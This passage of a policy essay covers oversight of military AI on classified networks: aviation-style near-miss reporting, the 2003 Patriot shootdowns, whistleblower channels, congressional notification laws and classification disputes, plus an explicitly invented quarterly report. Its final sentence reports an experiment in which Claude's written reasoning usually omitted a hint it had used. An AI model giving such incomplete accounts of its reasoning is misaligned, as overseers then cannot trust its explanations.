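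The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report errors and near misses, but it also fines pilots and suspends their licences. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognised pilots would not trust it with their mistakes. NASA, which has no power over pilots, has therefore run the reporting system since April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

Anyone involved in aviation can file a report online or by post. The top of the form, called the identification strip, has the person's name and contact details. Two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics read each report within five working days. They may call the reporter to clarify a detail. NASA then removes everything that could identify the people involved and sends the strip back with a time stamp as proof of filing. It keeps no copy of the strip and destroys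 the original report, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

The FAA cannot use a report, "or information derived therefrom", to punish anyone. It can still record a violation it learns of in another way, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person meets the conditions in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The violation must have been inadvertent and must not reveal a lack of competence, and the person must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The person must also have sent the report within 10 days of the event or of becoming aware of it, and can use the returned strip to prove the date.

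The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, with the reporter's name still attached. As of 2021, the FAA knew of no breach of confidentiality since NASA took over.

When a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it, but it cannot order a repair. After a 2023 notice about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. NASA received 9,881 reports in April 2026 and issued 52 alerts, or one for every 190 reports, according to NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026). In the early years it received about 400 reports a month.

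NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify reports, and FAA's *Business Rules* says that under 20% of them enter the searchable database. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is.

AOPA, a pilots' association, found that about 42% of reports involved no broken rules, so the waiver is not the only reason people report. It probably matters to many of the people who filed the other 58%.

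The military would have trouble keeping reporters anonymous by removing their names. A classified network records who opened which file and when, so a commander with access to the logs could often identify the reporter. In a targeting team of ten, the details of the incident might be enough to identify them. Congress would have to forbid commanders from searching logs for a reporter's identity, and the receiving office would have to remove unit names and exact times before sharing a case.

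The military would also need an independent body to receive reports, as NASA does for aviation. Under the House bill, the Secretary would choose an official who would be in much the same position as the FAA. Cleared analysts at one of the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories would be more independent, provided that people filing reports could reach them over the classified networks they already use.

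### Two investigations of one accident

The US military already promises confidentiality to some witnesses. After a serious aircraft accident, it usually runs two investigations. A safety board looks for the cause to prevent future accidents, and it can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to discipline them. A separate legal investigation gathers evidence for discipline, lawsuits, families and the public. Both receive the wreckage and flight data, but the safety board's confidential interviews and deliberations stay within the safety system under a protection called the safety privilege.

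The public sees only the legal investigation. After an F-16 from Misawa Air Base in Japan dropped an inert bomb outside a practice range in 2019, the published report gave pilot error as the cause, according to Pacific Air Forces' *Air Force releases findings on 2019 Misawa F-16CM mishap*.

The case for the privilege is that a mechanic who fears a court martial may say nothing while other aircraft with the same fault keep flying. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold confidential statements that Captain Richard Hoover and the airman responsible for his parachute had given to a safety board. Hoover had been injured while ejecting from an F-106 and sued the makers of his equipment, who asked for the statements.

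Much of the burden falls on injured people and bereaved families. The courts generally bar service members from suing the government over injuries connected with their service, so they and their families may be able to sue only a manufacturer, and they have to do it without the safety board's interviews. Federal law also prohibits them from using the public report's opinion about the cause as evidence.

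Congress has a stronger claim to the privileged material, since the Freedom of Information Act gives agencies no authority to withhold anything from Congress. The services still resist sharing these reports, arguing that witnesses would stop talking. Lawmakers who read one cannot easily quote it in public.

Secrecy can also keep the findings of an accident investigation from the public. After maintenance staff damaged a Minuteman III nuclear missile in its silo in 2014, Air Force Global Strike Command published a short statement about its investigation, but the Air Force kept the full report secret.

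AI targeting errors usually don't get a safety investigation. The military does not usually treat a strike on the wrong building as an accident, so it orders only a command investigation, as it did after Minab. The analysts who handled the target then have no safety board they can speak to in confidence.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system whose software classifies radar tracks for its operators. During the invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft within 11 days.

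At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew sent an electronic identification query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the jet's two airmen.

The British inquiry, summarised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing causes. The software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The crew had also not loaded the codes for one of the identification modes. The Tornado's own identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of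 power that the cockpit did not display. The inquiry also found that the software would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited before firing.

The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Central Command said it would look for "procedural changes", according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The air power historian Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, wrote that several aircrews had to manoeuvre hard and call radar control planes to make a Patriot battery break its lock.

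On 2 April 2003 a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which also marked the jet as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made the batteries and the command centre more confident. The command centre ordered two missile launches, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Central Command took more than 20 months to publish these findings (*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, The Washington Post, 2004).

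The British report took 12 months, partly because of trouble getting American technical data in a usable format, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*.

The identification equipment had performed badly in many training exercises before the war. A Defense Science Board task force (2005) wrote that it "remains puzzled" about why this weakness had never attracted enough support for a thorough fix. According to a July 2003 Army briefing, operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in tracking aircraft had weakened (Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003)).

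### What a warning could have changed

The staff of a good near-miss system would have collected the exercise failures and pressed for a repair before the invasion. On 23 March they could have told every battery that the software had labelled a friendly jet as a missile, that a silent transponder did not prove an aircraft hostile, and that crews should check their codes and their link to headquarters. Over the following days, pilots' reports of radar locks would have shown where else this was happening. American units fired on only 11 targets in the whole war, two of them friendly, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, so near-miss reports would have given the Army more cases to learn from without more deaths.

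It is unknown whether this would have saved White. The software misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so a warning about only the first error would not have covered the second. Commanders also knew about the Tornado within hours, and the published summaries do not describe what they told Patriot crews. A broader warning that the software could mistake any friendly aircraft for a missile might have made the command centre slower to treat two batteries' agreement as confirmation.

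The lessons of both shootdowns were slow to come out because publication waited for the full inquiries. Punishment was not the main obstacle, since Central Command found no negligence by the crew that hit the Tornado and disciplined nobody for either shootdown (American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)). Even NASA's five working days would be too slow in a war. A same-day alert needs someone whose job is to remove the sensitive details and send it out long before anyone has settled the cause.

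The problem has since recurred at sea. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group after mistaking it for a Houthi anti-ship missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy published its investigation almost a year later.

### The House bill's protected channel

The House bill protects people who use its voluntary channel only narrowly. The House Armed Services Committee's May draft barred the Department from punishing or retaliating against someone who reported in good faith "on the basis of that report alone".

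The word "alone" leaves a large gap in the clause's protection. A commander could read an officer's report, look up the log it describes, and punish the officer based on the log. A commander could also retaliate partly because of the report and partly for some small fault that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* warns contractors that the clause may protect them less than they hope.

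Airlines' internal reporting programmes have a similar rule. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, an employer can usually still discipline a worker unless the report was its only source of information. But airline staff can also report to NASA, where the ban on using derived information applies.

The draft has other weaknesses:

- It restrains only "the Department", so a contractor could dismiss an engineer who reported a fault in its product.
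- It may not cover compulsory reports.
- It requires procedures to protect secret and proprietary information, but not the reporter's identity.
- It sets no deadline for handling a complaint of retaliation and offers no remedy.

Congress could fix most of this with existing language. The FAA's phrase about derived information would stop commanders from using a report to find evidence. Under the law that protects most civilian government employees, an employee need only show that a disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the punishment. The agency must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. Senator Schiff's proposal already includes anonymous channels.

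### Channels for classified complaints

Someone who distrusts the Department's AI official, or who has already reported a fault without result, can use older reporting channels, which do not include giving classified information to a journalist.

| Channel | Who can use it | Deadlines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence inspector general | Service members, civilian staff and contractors' employees | None for most complaints; 180 days for a reprisal inquiry, which the office can extend | The Secretary can stop some investigations |
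| Intelligence whistleblower procedure | Staff and contractors of agencies such as the National Security Agency | 14 days for the inspector general, then 7 for the agency head | Covers only "urgent concerns"; courts cannot review the handling |
| Members and committees of Congress | Service members, and civilian staff within limits | None | Aides need clearance, and members can only press for action |
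| House bill's AI channel (proposed) | Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors | None | The Secretary chooses the official who receives reports |

Service members have broad protection when they lawfully contact an inspector general or a member of Congress. When they tell other officials, the law generally protects them only if they report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, a specific danger to the public or something similar. A report that an officer kept a clinic off the target list might not qualify. The Department should therefore formally add the AI official to the list of protected recipients.

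If a service member complains of reprisal, the inspector general has 180 days to report, and the service's civilian head then has 30 days to decide on a remedy. The service member could therefore wait 210 days even if everyone met the deadlines. Contractors' employees can go to court after a similar wait, but the law excludes those working for intelligence agencies.

Civilian staff outside the intelligence agencies are protected when they give Congress classified information, but not if it includes details that reveal intelligence sources and methods. A target file is likely to contain such details. These employees would be safer asking the committee's security staff how to hand over the material before describing it to anyone.

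The intelligence procedure dates from 1998. An employee reports an "urgent concern", meaning a serious problem or violation in an intelligence activity, to the inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. If it is, the agency head has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If not, the employee can approach the committees directly, but must first tell the agency head and follow the head's instructions for contacting them securely.

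These 21 days would have covered more than half of the 40-day air campaign in Iran. The agency head can also miss the deadline. In 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence held it back after the Justice Department advised that it did not concern an intelligence activity. The committees received it 23 days late, after the inspector general had told them it existed. The same argument could block a complaint about targeting software if the Department described the software as an operational tool.

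Retaliation through a security clearance is hard to reverse. The law forbids agencies from revoking a clearance as punishment for a lawful complaint, but the employee must first appeal to the agency that revoked it, and the outside panel of inspectors general can only recommend that the agency change its decision. The appeal panel suggested for auditors could also hear these cases.

### Protecting reporters without excusing misconduct

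Suppose three officers each approve a strike on a building whose file contains a picture of a playground, and all three submit reports that night. One never saw the picture because the screen hid it. Another saw it and approved the strike anyway because the shift was ending. The third knew the building was a school and altered the log afterwards.

Aviation's rules would spare the officer who never saw the picture from punishment, but not the one who altered the log. The tired officer's case is harder because the approval was deliberate but the error was not. Commanders should be free to protect civilians by taking that officer off targeting work for retraining, but they should need evidence from outside the report before issuing a reprimand.

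Excluding accidents from protection, as aviation does, would be a mistake here. The exclusion does little harm in aviation because investigators examine a crash whether or not the pilot reports it. After a strike abroad, the unit may be the only Americans who suspect that civilians died, and an officer who would lose all protection by saying so might wait for someone else to find out. Protection from administrative penalties should therefore cover fatal strikes as well, but not crimes.

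Even a narrow promise of immunity can hamper a prosecution. In 1990 a federal appeals court set aside Oliver North's convictions in the Iran-Contra affair because testimony he had given Congress under immunity might have influenced trial witnesses. Military prosecutors could reduce that risk by working from a sealed copy of the logs, made automatically at the time of the strike, and by never seeing the officer's report.

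Bereaved families could reasonably see confidentiality as a cover-up. To limit the harm, only the reporter's account should be confidential. The images, times, software version and approvals should go to the accountability investigation and to Congress, whether or not anyone filed a report.

People also need to know in advance which of their statements could count against them. When the Navy released its investigations of the Gettysburg shootdown and other mishaps, it said it had taken "appropriate accountability actions" and was "committed to being a learning organization" (The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025)). A sailor reading that could not tell whether an honest account of the next mistake would be used for learning or for discipline.

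The FAA's 10-day limit on filing reports prevents pilots from waiting to file until they hear that investigators are coming. For targeting errors, the limit should be about 24 hours from when the officer notices the mistake, so that a warning can still reach other units in time.

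## Reporting to Congress in closed session

Most of what Congress learns about AI errors on classified networks will come from closed sessions. These are committee meetings that exclude the public, and they take place in a secure room when members discuss classified matters. Members have a few minutes each to question officials who know far more than they do. Several laws require the Department to tell committees about secret operations, but the use of AI in an operation does not by itself trigger any of the main ones.

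### How a closed session works

A committee must vote in public before it can meet in closed session. Under the House Armed Services Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services* (2026), a majority of members must be present in open session and decide by recorded vote that disclosure would endanger national security, compromise sensitive law enforcement information or break a law or House rule. The committee's printed roster has 57 members, so at least 29 must attend. The vote covers the rest of that day, and the committee can vote to add up to five more consecutive days of hearings. Senate committees also close their meetings by recorded vote.

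Members and witnesses meet in a sensitive compartmented information facility, a room built to prevent eavesdropping, and leave their phones outside. House members take an oath of secrecy once in each two-year Congress, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), senators do not.

A witness must normally submit a written statement 48 hours before the hearing. If the statement is classified, members can read it only in the committee's rooms, where it should be available at least a day before the hearing. At the hearing, each member has five minutes for questions, including the witness's answers. A round of all 57 members would take four and three-quarter hours, and the chair decides whether to hold more.

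Cleared committee staff can attend closed sessions. Each member may also name one personal aide with a top secret clearance to attend closed hearings, but not closed briefings, which are less formal, so members lose those aides if the Department offers a briefing instead. The House also bars members' personal aides from compartmented intelligence, so an aide would have to leave a hearing when the witness turned to intercepted messages. Senators may have two cleared personal aides, or three if they sit on the Armed Services Committee.

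The House committee does not publish transcripts of its closed hearings. Notes on classified matters are classified, so members have to leave them in secure storage and come back to read them. The House intelligence committee decides whether visiting members may take notes.

### Which committees have a claim

The armed services committees write defence policy and oversee the Department. The defence subcommittees of the appropriations committees decide what it can spend. The intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies, including those inside the Department, such as the National Security Agency.

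One AI model can fall under all of these reporting rules, depending on how it is used. Suppose government hackers use it against a foreign network. If they are collecting intelligence, the agency must keep the intelligence committees informed. If a military unit is disabling the network, the Department may have to notify the armed services and appropriations committees. If the president has ordered sabotage that the United States intends to deny, perhaps only eight leaders of Congress will be told.

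The House Armed Services Committee also divides responsibility internally. One subcommittee handles AI and cyber operations, another handles military intelligence and special operations, and the full committee retains ongoing military operations. A question about how officers used Maven in Iran falls partly under all three.

The Senate intelligence committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which is separate from the defence bill, also has sections on AI in targeting. They cover reviewing how intelligence agencies use AI to support targeting, labelling AI outputs in targeting work and reporting novel uses. If both bills passed, the intelligence committees could learn about problems with targeting software that the armed services committees had not heard about, and vice versa.

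### What the law already requires

Section 130f of title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to notify the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military operation". The term covers lethal or capture operations aimed at particular people, operations in self-defence or in defence of foreign partners, and rescues. A strike on a building is usually outside the definition unless the military was aiming at someone in particular or acting in self-defence. The raid that captured Nicolás Maduro appears to fit the definition, but the statute doesn't list what a notice must contain, so the Department could have described the raid without mentioning Claude.

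The rule for cyber operations, in section 395 of the U.S. Code, has the same 48-hour deadline. It covers military operations meant to have an effect on a terrorist group or on a country the United States is not openly fighting. It applies only if officials rated at least one risk, such as collateral effects or political retaliation, as medium or high, or if the Secretary decided that notice is appropriate. The rule would probably cover an AI agent that disabled a Russian server in peacetime, but not the same agent attacking Iran during the war. It also would not cover an agent that strayed onto a neutral country's network by mistake, because nobody intended an effect there.

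A related section requires the Department to report each use of an approved cyber weapon within 48 hours and to send the combined results of its legal reviews every quarter, with no exception for open war. If the Department approved an AI hacking tool as a weapon, it would have to report each use. But if a general-purpose model only wrote the attack code, the code would be the weapon, and the notice could omit the model.

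Under a stricter rule in section 119 of the U.S. Code, the Department cannot start a special access programme until it has notified the defence committees and waited 30 days. The Secretary can withhold details from a report to the committees if including them would harm national security, but must then give them to the chair and senior minority member of each committee and defence subcommittee, at most 12 people. The duty to report every year on all these programmes lapsed at the end of 2021, according to a note in the Code. Installing a commercial model on an existing programme's computers would not start a new programme, so the 30-day rule would not apply.

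Covert action has the most elaborate procedure. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to sign a "finding" that the action supports foreign policy and is important to national security. The intelligence committees must normally receive the finding in writing before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit access to the "Gang of Eight": the party leaders in each chamber and the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees. Congress created this option in 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. A president who uses it must give reasons in writing and provide the other committee members with a general description of the finding. Every 180 days, the president must give all members of both committees access to the finding or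 renew the reasons for limiting it.

The definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities and work whose main purpose is gathering intelligence, so it leaves out nearly all the AI described so far. Even in a covert action, the finding would have to name the participating agencies but not their contractors, which would include the AI supplier. If an agency later began using AI to choose targets, the president would have to report it only if it was a significant change or undertaking. Ashley Deeks suggests that the riskiest AI uses should follow the covert action model. This would close the gap, because those uses would themselves require notice to Congress.

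The most useful existing law for AI mistakes may be the least specific one, the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*. It requires agencies to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant intelligence failures. Agencies must report such failures in writing, giving the facts and explaining why the failure matters. An outdated site record that led to a strike on a school could well qualify, whether or not software was at fault. But the agency decides what is significant, and it can withhold details to protect sources and methods. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed* explains that, in practice, agencies have generally informed the chairs and senior minority members, who then let the rest of the committee see the material.

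| Duty | Who hears, and when | AI use it would probably catch | AI use it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive military operations | Defence committees, within 48 hours after | A raid on a named person that officers planned with AI, though the notice need not mention the AI | Most strikes on buildings |
| Sensitive cyber operations | Defence committees, within 48 hours after | An AI agent attacking a country with which the United States is at peace | Attacks in an open war, low-risk operations and accidents |
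| Cyber weapons | Defence committees, within 48 hours of use | An AI tool that the Department has approved as a weapon | A general model that helps write attack code |
| Special access programmes | Defence committees, 30 days before the start | A new secret programme built around AI | A new model inside an old programme |
| Covert action | Intelligence committees or eight leaders, normally before the start | A deniable operation that happens to use AI | Ordinary military targeting |
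| Intelligence failures | Intelligence committees, with no fixed deadline | A serious error in AI-assisted analysis | Errors that the agency considers minor |

The defence committees also have a general right of access to any classified programme within their jurisdiction. Since 2021 the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* has forbidden the Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence to limit that access. Members can cite this provision if an official refuses to answer a question, but they must first know enough to ask it.

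### What the bills would add

Senator Gillibrand's bill is the proposal that would require notice because of the AI itself. The Secretary would have to notify the armed services committees at least 15 days before the first operational deployment of a category of "high-consequence" AI. In extraordinary circumstances, the Secretary could give notice up to 48 hours after deployment, with a statement of reasons. The notice would describe the system, its mission and its safeguards, summarise the testing and identify the people accountable for decisions. The Department would also have to brief the committees each year.

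The word "category" is a serious weakness in the bill. Target recommendation is one category, and the military has used AI for it since at least 2019. A Department lawyer could argue that the first deployment in that category happened years ago and that no notice is due, even for a new model or a new war. Congress could instead apply the notice requirement to each system. Notice of every model update would overwhelm the committees, so the 15-day notice could be reserved for new systems and new uses, and a regular report could list the updates.

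The notices would also go to too few committees, because the bill sends them, and its incident notices, only to the armed services committees. The appropriations subcommittees would fund systems without being notified about them. The intelligence committees would not be notified of high-consequence uses at the National Security Agency, although the bill's list of such uses includes cyber operations and some surveillance in the United States. A short amendment could add both sets of committees.

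The Coons-Reed bill would exempt some autonomous weapons from its legal and review requirements if the Secretary found them safer and more reliable than the alternatives and a person continuously supervised them. According to Just Security, the exemption would apply only if the Department told Congress how it meant to use the weapon and Congress did not object.

The committees' silence is weak evidence of consent. A notice that arrived in August, when Congress is usually away, might go unread until after the weapon was in use. An objection might also lack legal force. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot overrule the executive through a vote in one chamber, and a committee has less authority than a chamber. The Department might still respect a committee's objection because it needs the committee's goodwill. But the weapon should go through the ordinary review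 unless the committees have replied.

### How classified briefings fail

Members of Congress have complained for decades about what they learn in closed briefings. According to the Congressional Research Service (2019), observers described past notifications as oral, often cursory, and limited to committee chairs, senior minority members and one or two senior aides.

The best-documented complaint concerns the National Security Agency's surveillance programme after the September 2001 attacks, which intercepted some Americans' international communications without warrants. On 17 July 2003 Vice President Dick Cheney and intelligence officials briefed a few congressional leaders. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, wrote to Cheney by hand the same day. He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult his staff or a lawyer, so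 he could not evaluate or endorse the programme. He kept a sealed copy of the letter and released it in December 2005, after The New York Times had revealed the surveillance. Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the committee, replied that a senator had plenty of ways to press the executive and that Rockefeller had not used them. That is fair, but Rockefeller would have had to decide which to use without advice on whether the programme was lawful or effective.

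The CIA's interrogation programme shows how late a briefing can come. The agency waterboarded a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, in August 2002 and first briefed the leaders of the intelligence committees on its interrogation methods that September. According to the Senate committee's study, published in 2014, the CIA did not brief the committee's other members until 6 September 2006, hours before President Bush publicly acknowledged the agency's secret prisons.

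Lawmakers and the CIA also disagreed about what the agency had said in briefings. Nancy Pelosi, who attended one in September 2002, later insisted that officials had told her they were not using waterboarding. The agency's records indicated that she had heard about techniques already in use. When the CIA listed its briefings in 2009, it said Senator Bob Graham had attended four. Graham checked his daily notebooks and found only one, and the agency accepted that the other dates were wrong. A written notice and a joint record of each meeting would have made his notebooks unnecessary.

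Divided responsibility has kept officials out of closed hearings altogether. The CIA and the military both carried out drone strikes, and they answered to different committees. In February 2014 Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, complained that the White House had prevented the CIA from taking part in a closed hearing on drones.

Members who learn something from classified material may be unable to discuss it publicly. By March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden knew from such material that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. He sent James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, a question about whether the agency collected data on millions of Americans, and asked it at a public hearing the next day. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden could not contradict him without revealing classified information. The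 public learned of the collection in June from documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked.

AI would make these problems worse. A member without a technical adviser might find a reported accuracy of 95% reassuring and not think to ask how many of the test cases were schools.

House committees adopt new rules at the start of each Congress, so the incoming majority can fix some of the problems with closed-session reporting in January without a new law. The Armed Services Committee could let a cleared technical adviser for each party attend briefings as well as hearings. It could refuse to treat an oral briefing as notice and keep a numbered list of questions that officials have promised to answer. The chair decides which committee posts need clearances, so the rules should also guarantee the minority its own cleared adviser.

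### A one-page report

Members need a document short enough to read in the secure room before a hearing, with the same headings each time so they can spot changes. The page below covers one quarter, and all its figures and systems are invented.

*AI on classified networks, July to September 2027 (invented example)*

| | Targeting support | Intelligence analysis | AI agents | Chatbots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
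| Systems in use | 6 | 41 | 18 | 9 | 74 |
| New or replaced this quarter | 2 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| Volume | 4,000 recommendations | 640,000 documents | 240,000 tasks | 2,600,000 sessions | |
| Incidents, highest grade | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Incidents, lower grades | 5 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 22 |
| Near misses, highest grade | 9 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 18 |
| Near misses, lower grades | 15 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 57 |
| All reports per 1,000 uses | 7.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | |
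| Same rate last quarter | 4.0 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.005 | |

| Item | This quarter (invented) |
|---|---|
| Audit results | System A, a targeting tool that made 3,000 of the recommendations: 6 wrong targets in 277 sampled cases (2.2%). Its reviewers caught 28 of 40 planted errors. System B, a translation model: no serious error in 300 cases |
| Overdue corrections | 3 of 14. The oldest is 143 days late: system A's screen still hides the dates of images |
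| Waivers | 2. The Secretary let targeting system C skip realistic testing until 30 November, and let one agent run without full logs until 15 October |
| Refused access | 1. The Secretary refused auditors the logs of a special access programme on 12 August |
| Auditors' disagreements | The auditors would raise three targeting near misses to the highest grade. They want system A suspended until its screen shows image dates. The Department wants to keep using it |

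The targeting column is the most worrying. Its rate of reports nearly doubled from the previous quarter, when there were 18 reports from 4,500 recommendations. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in 20.

The audit suggests that officers are still missing or not reporting many errors. If 2.2% of system A's 3,000 recommendations were wrong, that is about 65 wrong targets, compared with 30 reports for all six targeting systems. The sample is small, so the true number could be from about 24 to 140. A member with five minutes for questions could usefully ask why it has taken 143 days to add a date to a screen.

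The Department should supply the counts, because it holds the records. The auditors should check the counts and write the rows on audits, refused access and disagreements, and the Department should not edit those rows. Every committee with a claim to the page should receive it on the same day. A quarterly page would reach the committees sooner than the yearly totals in the House bill.

Security officials would have reason to object to listing so many unrepaired faults on one sheet, because a foreign spy who obtained it would know which system to attack. The sheet should therefore identify systems by code letters, with the key in a separate safe, and committees should number the copies. Details of a special access programme could go on a separate sheet for the few members entitled to see them, but the main sheet should still count the programme's incidents so that the totals are correct.

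### Should auditors brief the committees themselves?

If auditors sent their findings to the Secretary for the Department to present, the Department would choose the order, the emphasis and the witness, and the witness might not know how the auditors drew the sample. Members could learn more about what the logs contained by questioning an auditor who had read them. GAO staff and inspectors general already brief committees.

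The auditors should also be able to testify without asking permission. The White House budget office normally reviews what executive agencies plan to tell Congress, but since 1974 Congress has exempted several financial regulators, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, from needing approval for their testimony. An AI auditor inside the executive branch would need the same exemption.

There are good arguments against direct briefing. Commanders may stop speaking frankly to auditors who could repeat their words to a hostile senator. Members of both parties may try to turn an auditor into a witness for or against a war. An early finding may also be wrong, and a committee will not easily forget an alarming number. The Department has tolerated GAO's work for decades despite most of the same risks, but GAO does not usually report on strikes from the previous month.

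The executive branch also has a constitutional objection. In 1998, while Congress was writing the intelligence whistleblower procedure, the Clinton administration argued that employees could not have a right to give Congress classified information without their superiors' approval, because the president controls access to it. An administration could say the same about auditors in an executive agency. The argument would be harder to apply to GAO's staff, who work for Congress, but the Department could still refuse to give them the information.

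Direct briefing is worth these risks if auditors follow some limits. They should normally wait until the Department has had its 30 days to reply to a draft, then appear in the same session as its officials so that members hear both accounts together. The officials should leave for the last part, because an auditor may not want to describe a refusal of access in front of the person who ordered it. Members of both parties should receive the same briefing. Auditors should describe how a system performed but decline to say whether a campaign was wise.

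If auditors find a fault that could cause another wrongful strike, they should be free to tell the committees the same day they tell the commander, with the finding marked as provisional. Where the law lets only a committee's chair and senior minority member hear about a programme, the auditors should brief both members, each accompanied by one cleared technical adviser. Rockefeller had nobody to consult in 2003, and a senator reading an AI system's error rates would need advice at least as much.

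## Deciding what may stay secret

Auditors can tell a committee in a secure room that a targeting system keeps mistaking one kind of building for another. The members cannot repeat this outside, because the executive branch decides what is classified and usually for how long. Some findings would help an enemy and others would only embarrass the Department, but both may appear on the same page of an audit.

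### The case for secrecy

An enemy who learned the conditions in which a targeting system fails could use them to defeat it. For example, an enemy who knew how badly Maven did in snow in its early tests could have moved tanks during snowstorms. An enemy could also exploit a known error to lure American forces into hitting a clinic.

Audit evidence can also expose sources. If a published report quotes an intercepted call, the people on the line learn that someone was listening and change phones. An informant whose words appear in the report may be killed.

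Facts that look harmless can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose a quarterly report shows a rise in targeting errors from December to February, a contract notice asks for cold-weather cameras, and a base newsletter mentions a winter deployment. A reader with all three could work out which unit has a system that fails in the cold. GAO has warned that scattered data about military staff and equipment can threaten operations once someone combines them, and AI makes combining them easy.

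Commanders also need to act quickly, and officers who expect the public to read their notes may write less down. According to *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), even Ashley Deeks, who wants much stronger oversight, accepts that the United States and its allies "are going to need speed" against cyber attacks.

The executive's last argument is constitutional. In *Egan*, the Supreme Court said that the president's authority over national security information comes mainly from his role as commander in chief and does not depend on Congress. Presidents have relied on that passage ever since. But Congress has also legislated on secrets. The Atomic Energy Act, for example, defines which nuclear information is restricted. The courts have never settled exactly how far Congress can limit the president's authority in this area.

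### The case for disclosure

Officials can use the same powers to hide mistakes. In 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia. The widows of three civilian engineers sued, and the Air Force refused to show the accident report even to the judge. The Supreme Court accepted the refusal in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) without reading the report. The report became public decades later. It contained little about the equipment and much more about poor maintenance, including missing heat shields meant to prevent engine fires. An appeals court still declined to reopen the case, reasoning that details of the aircraft could have been sensitive at the time.

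Congress has trouble correcting this because it depends on the executive for most of what it knows about secret programmes. Classification also limits who in Congress can read a report. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, argued in a letter to the Pentagon's testing director that many of the staff who help members write policy would be unable to read a report issued only in classified form.

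Senator Ron Wyden, who could not publicly contradict the intelligence director in 2013, was in much the same position in March 2026. In a speech quoted in Schneier's *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse* (2026), he said he had spent years asking successive administrations to declassify a legal interpretation affecting Americans' privacy. He could tell voters that the interpretation existed but not what it allowed.

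Voters have the least information. They chose a new Congress in November 2026 while the Department was still withholding its report on the Minab school strike. People can reasonably disagree about whether the military should use AI to recommend targets, but they need to know roughly how often the AI is wrong and whether anyone fixes the errors.

### Does AI add a second black box?

In her book, Deeks argues that AI makes the secrecy problem worse because even the officials inside an agency cannot fully explain how a model reached its answer. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) sets out the consequences Deeks describes. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know that an intelligence report drew on AI, or what made a weapon fail, so they may not know which events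 to investigate. An official asked to justify a decision could respond both that the evidence is secret and that the software is hard to understand.

*Welcome to the Next War* (2024), a Higher Education Whisperer blog post on one of her talks, objects that developers can build AI systems that explain their decisions when asked. This objection is weak for language models, because in Anthropic's own experiment Claude's written reasoning usually left out the hint it had used.

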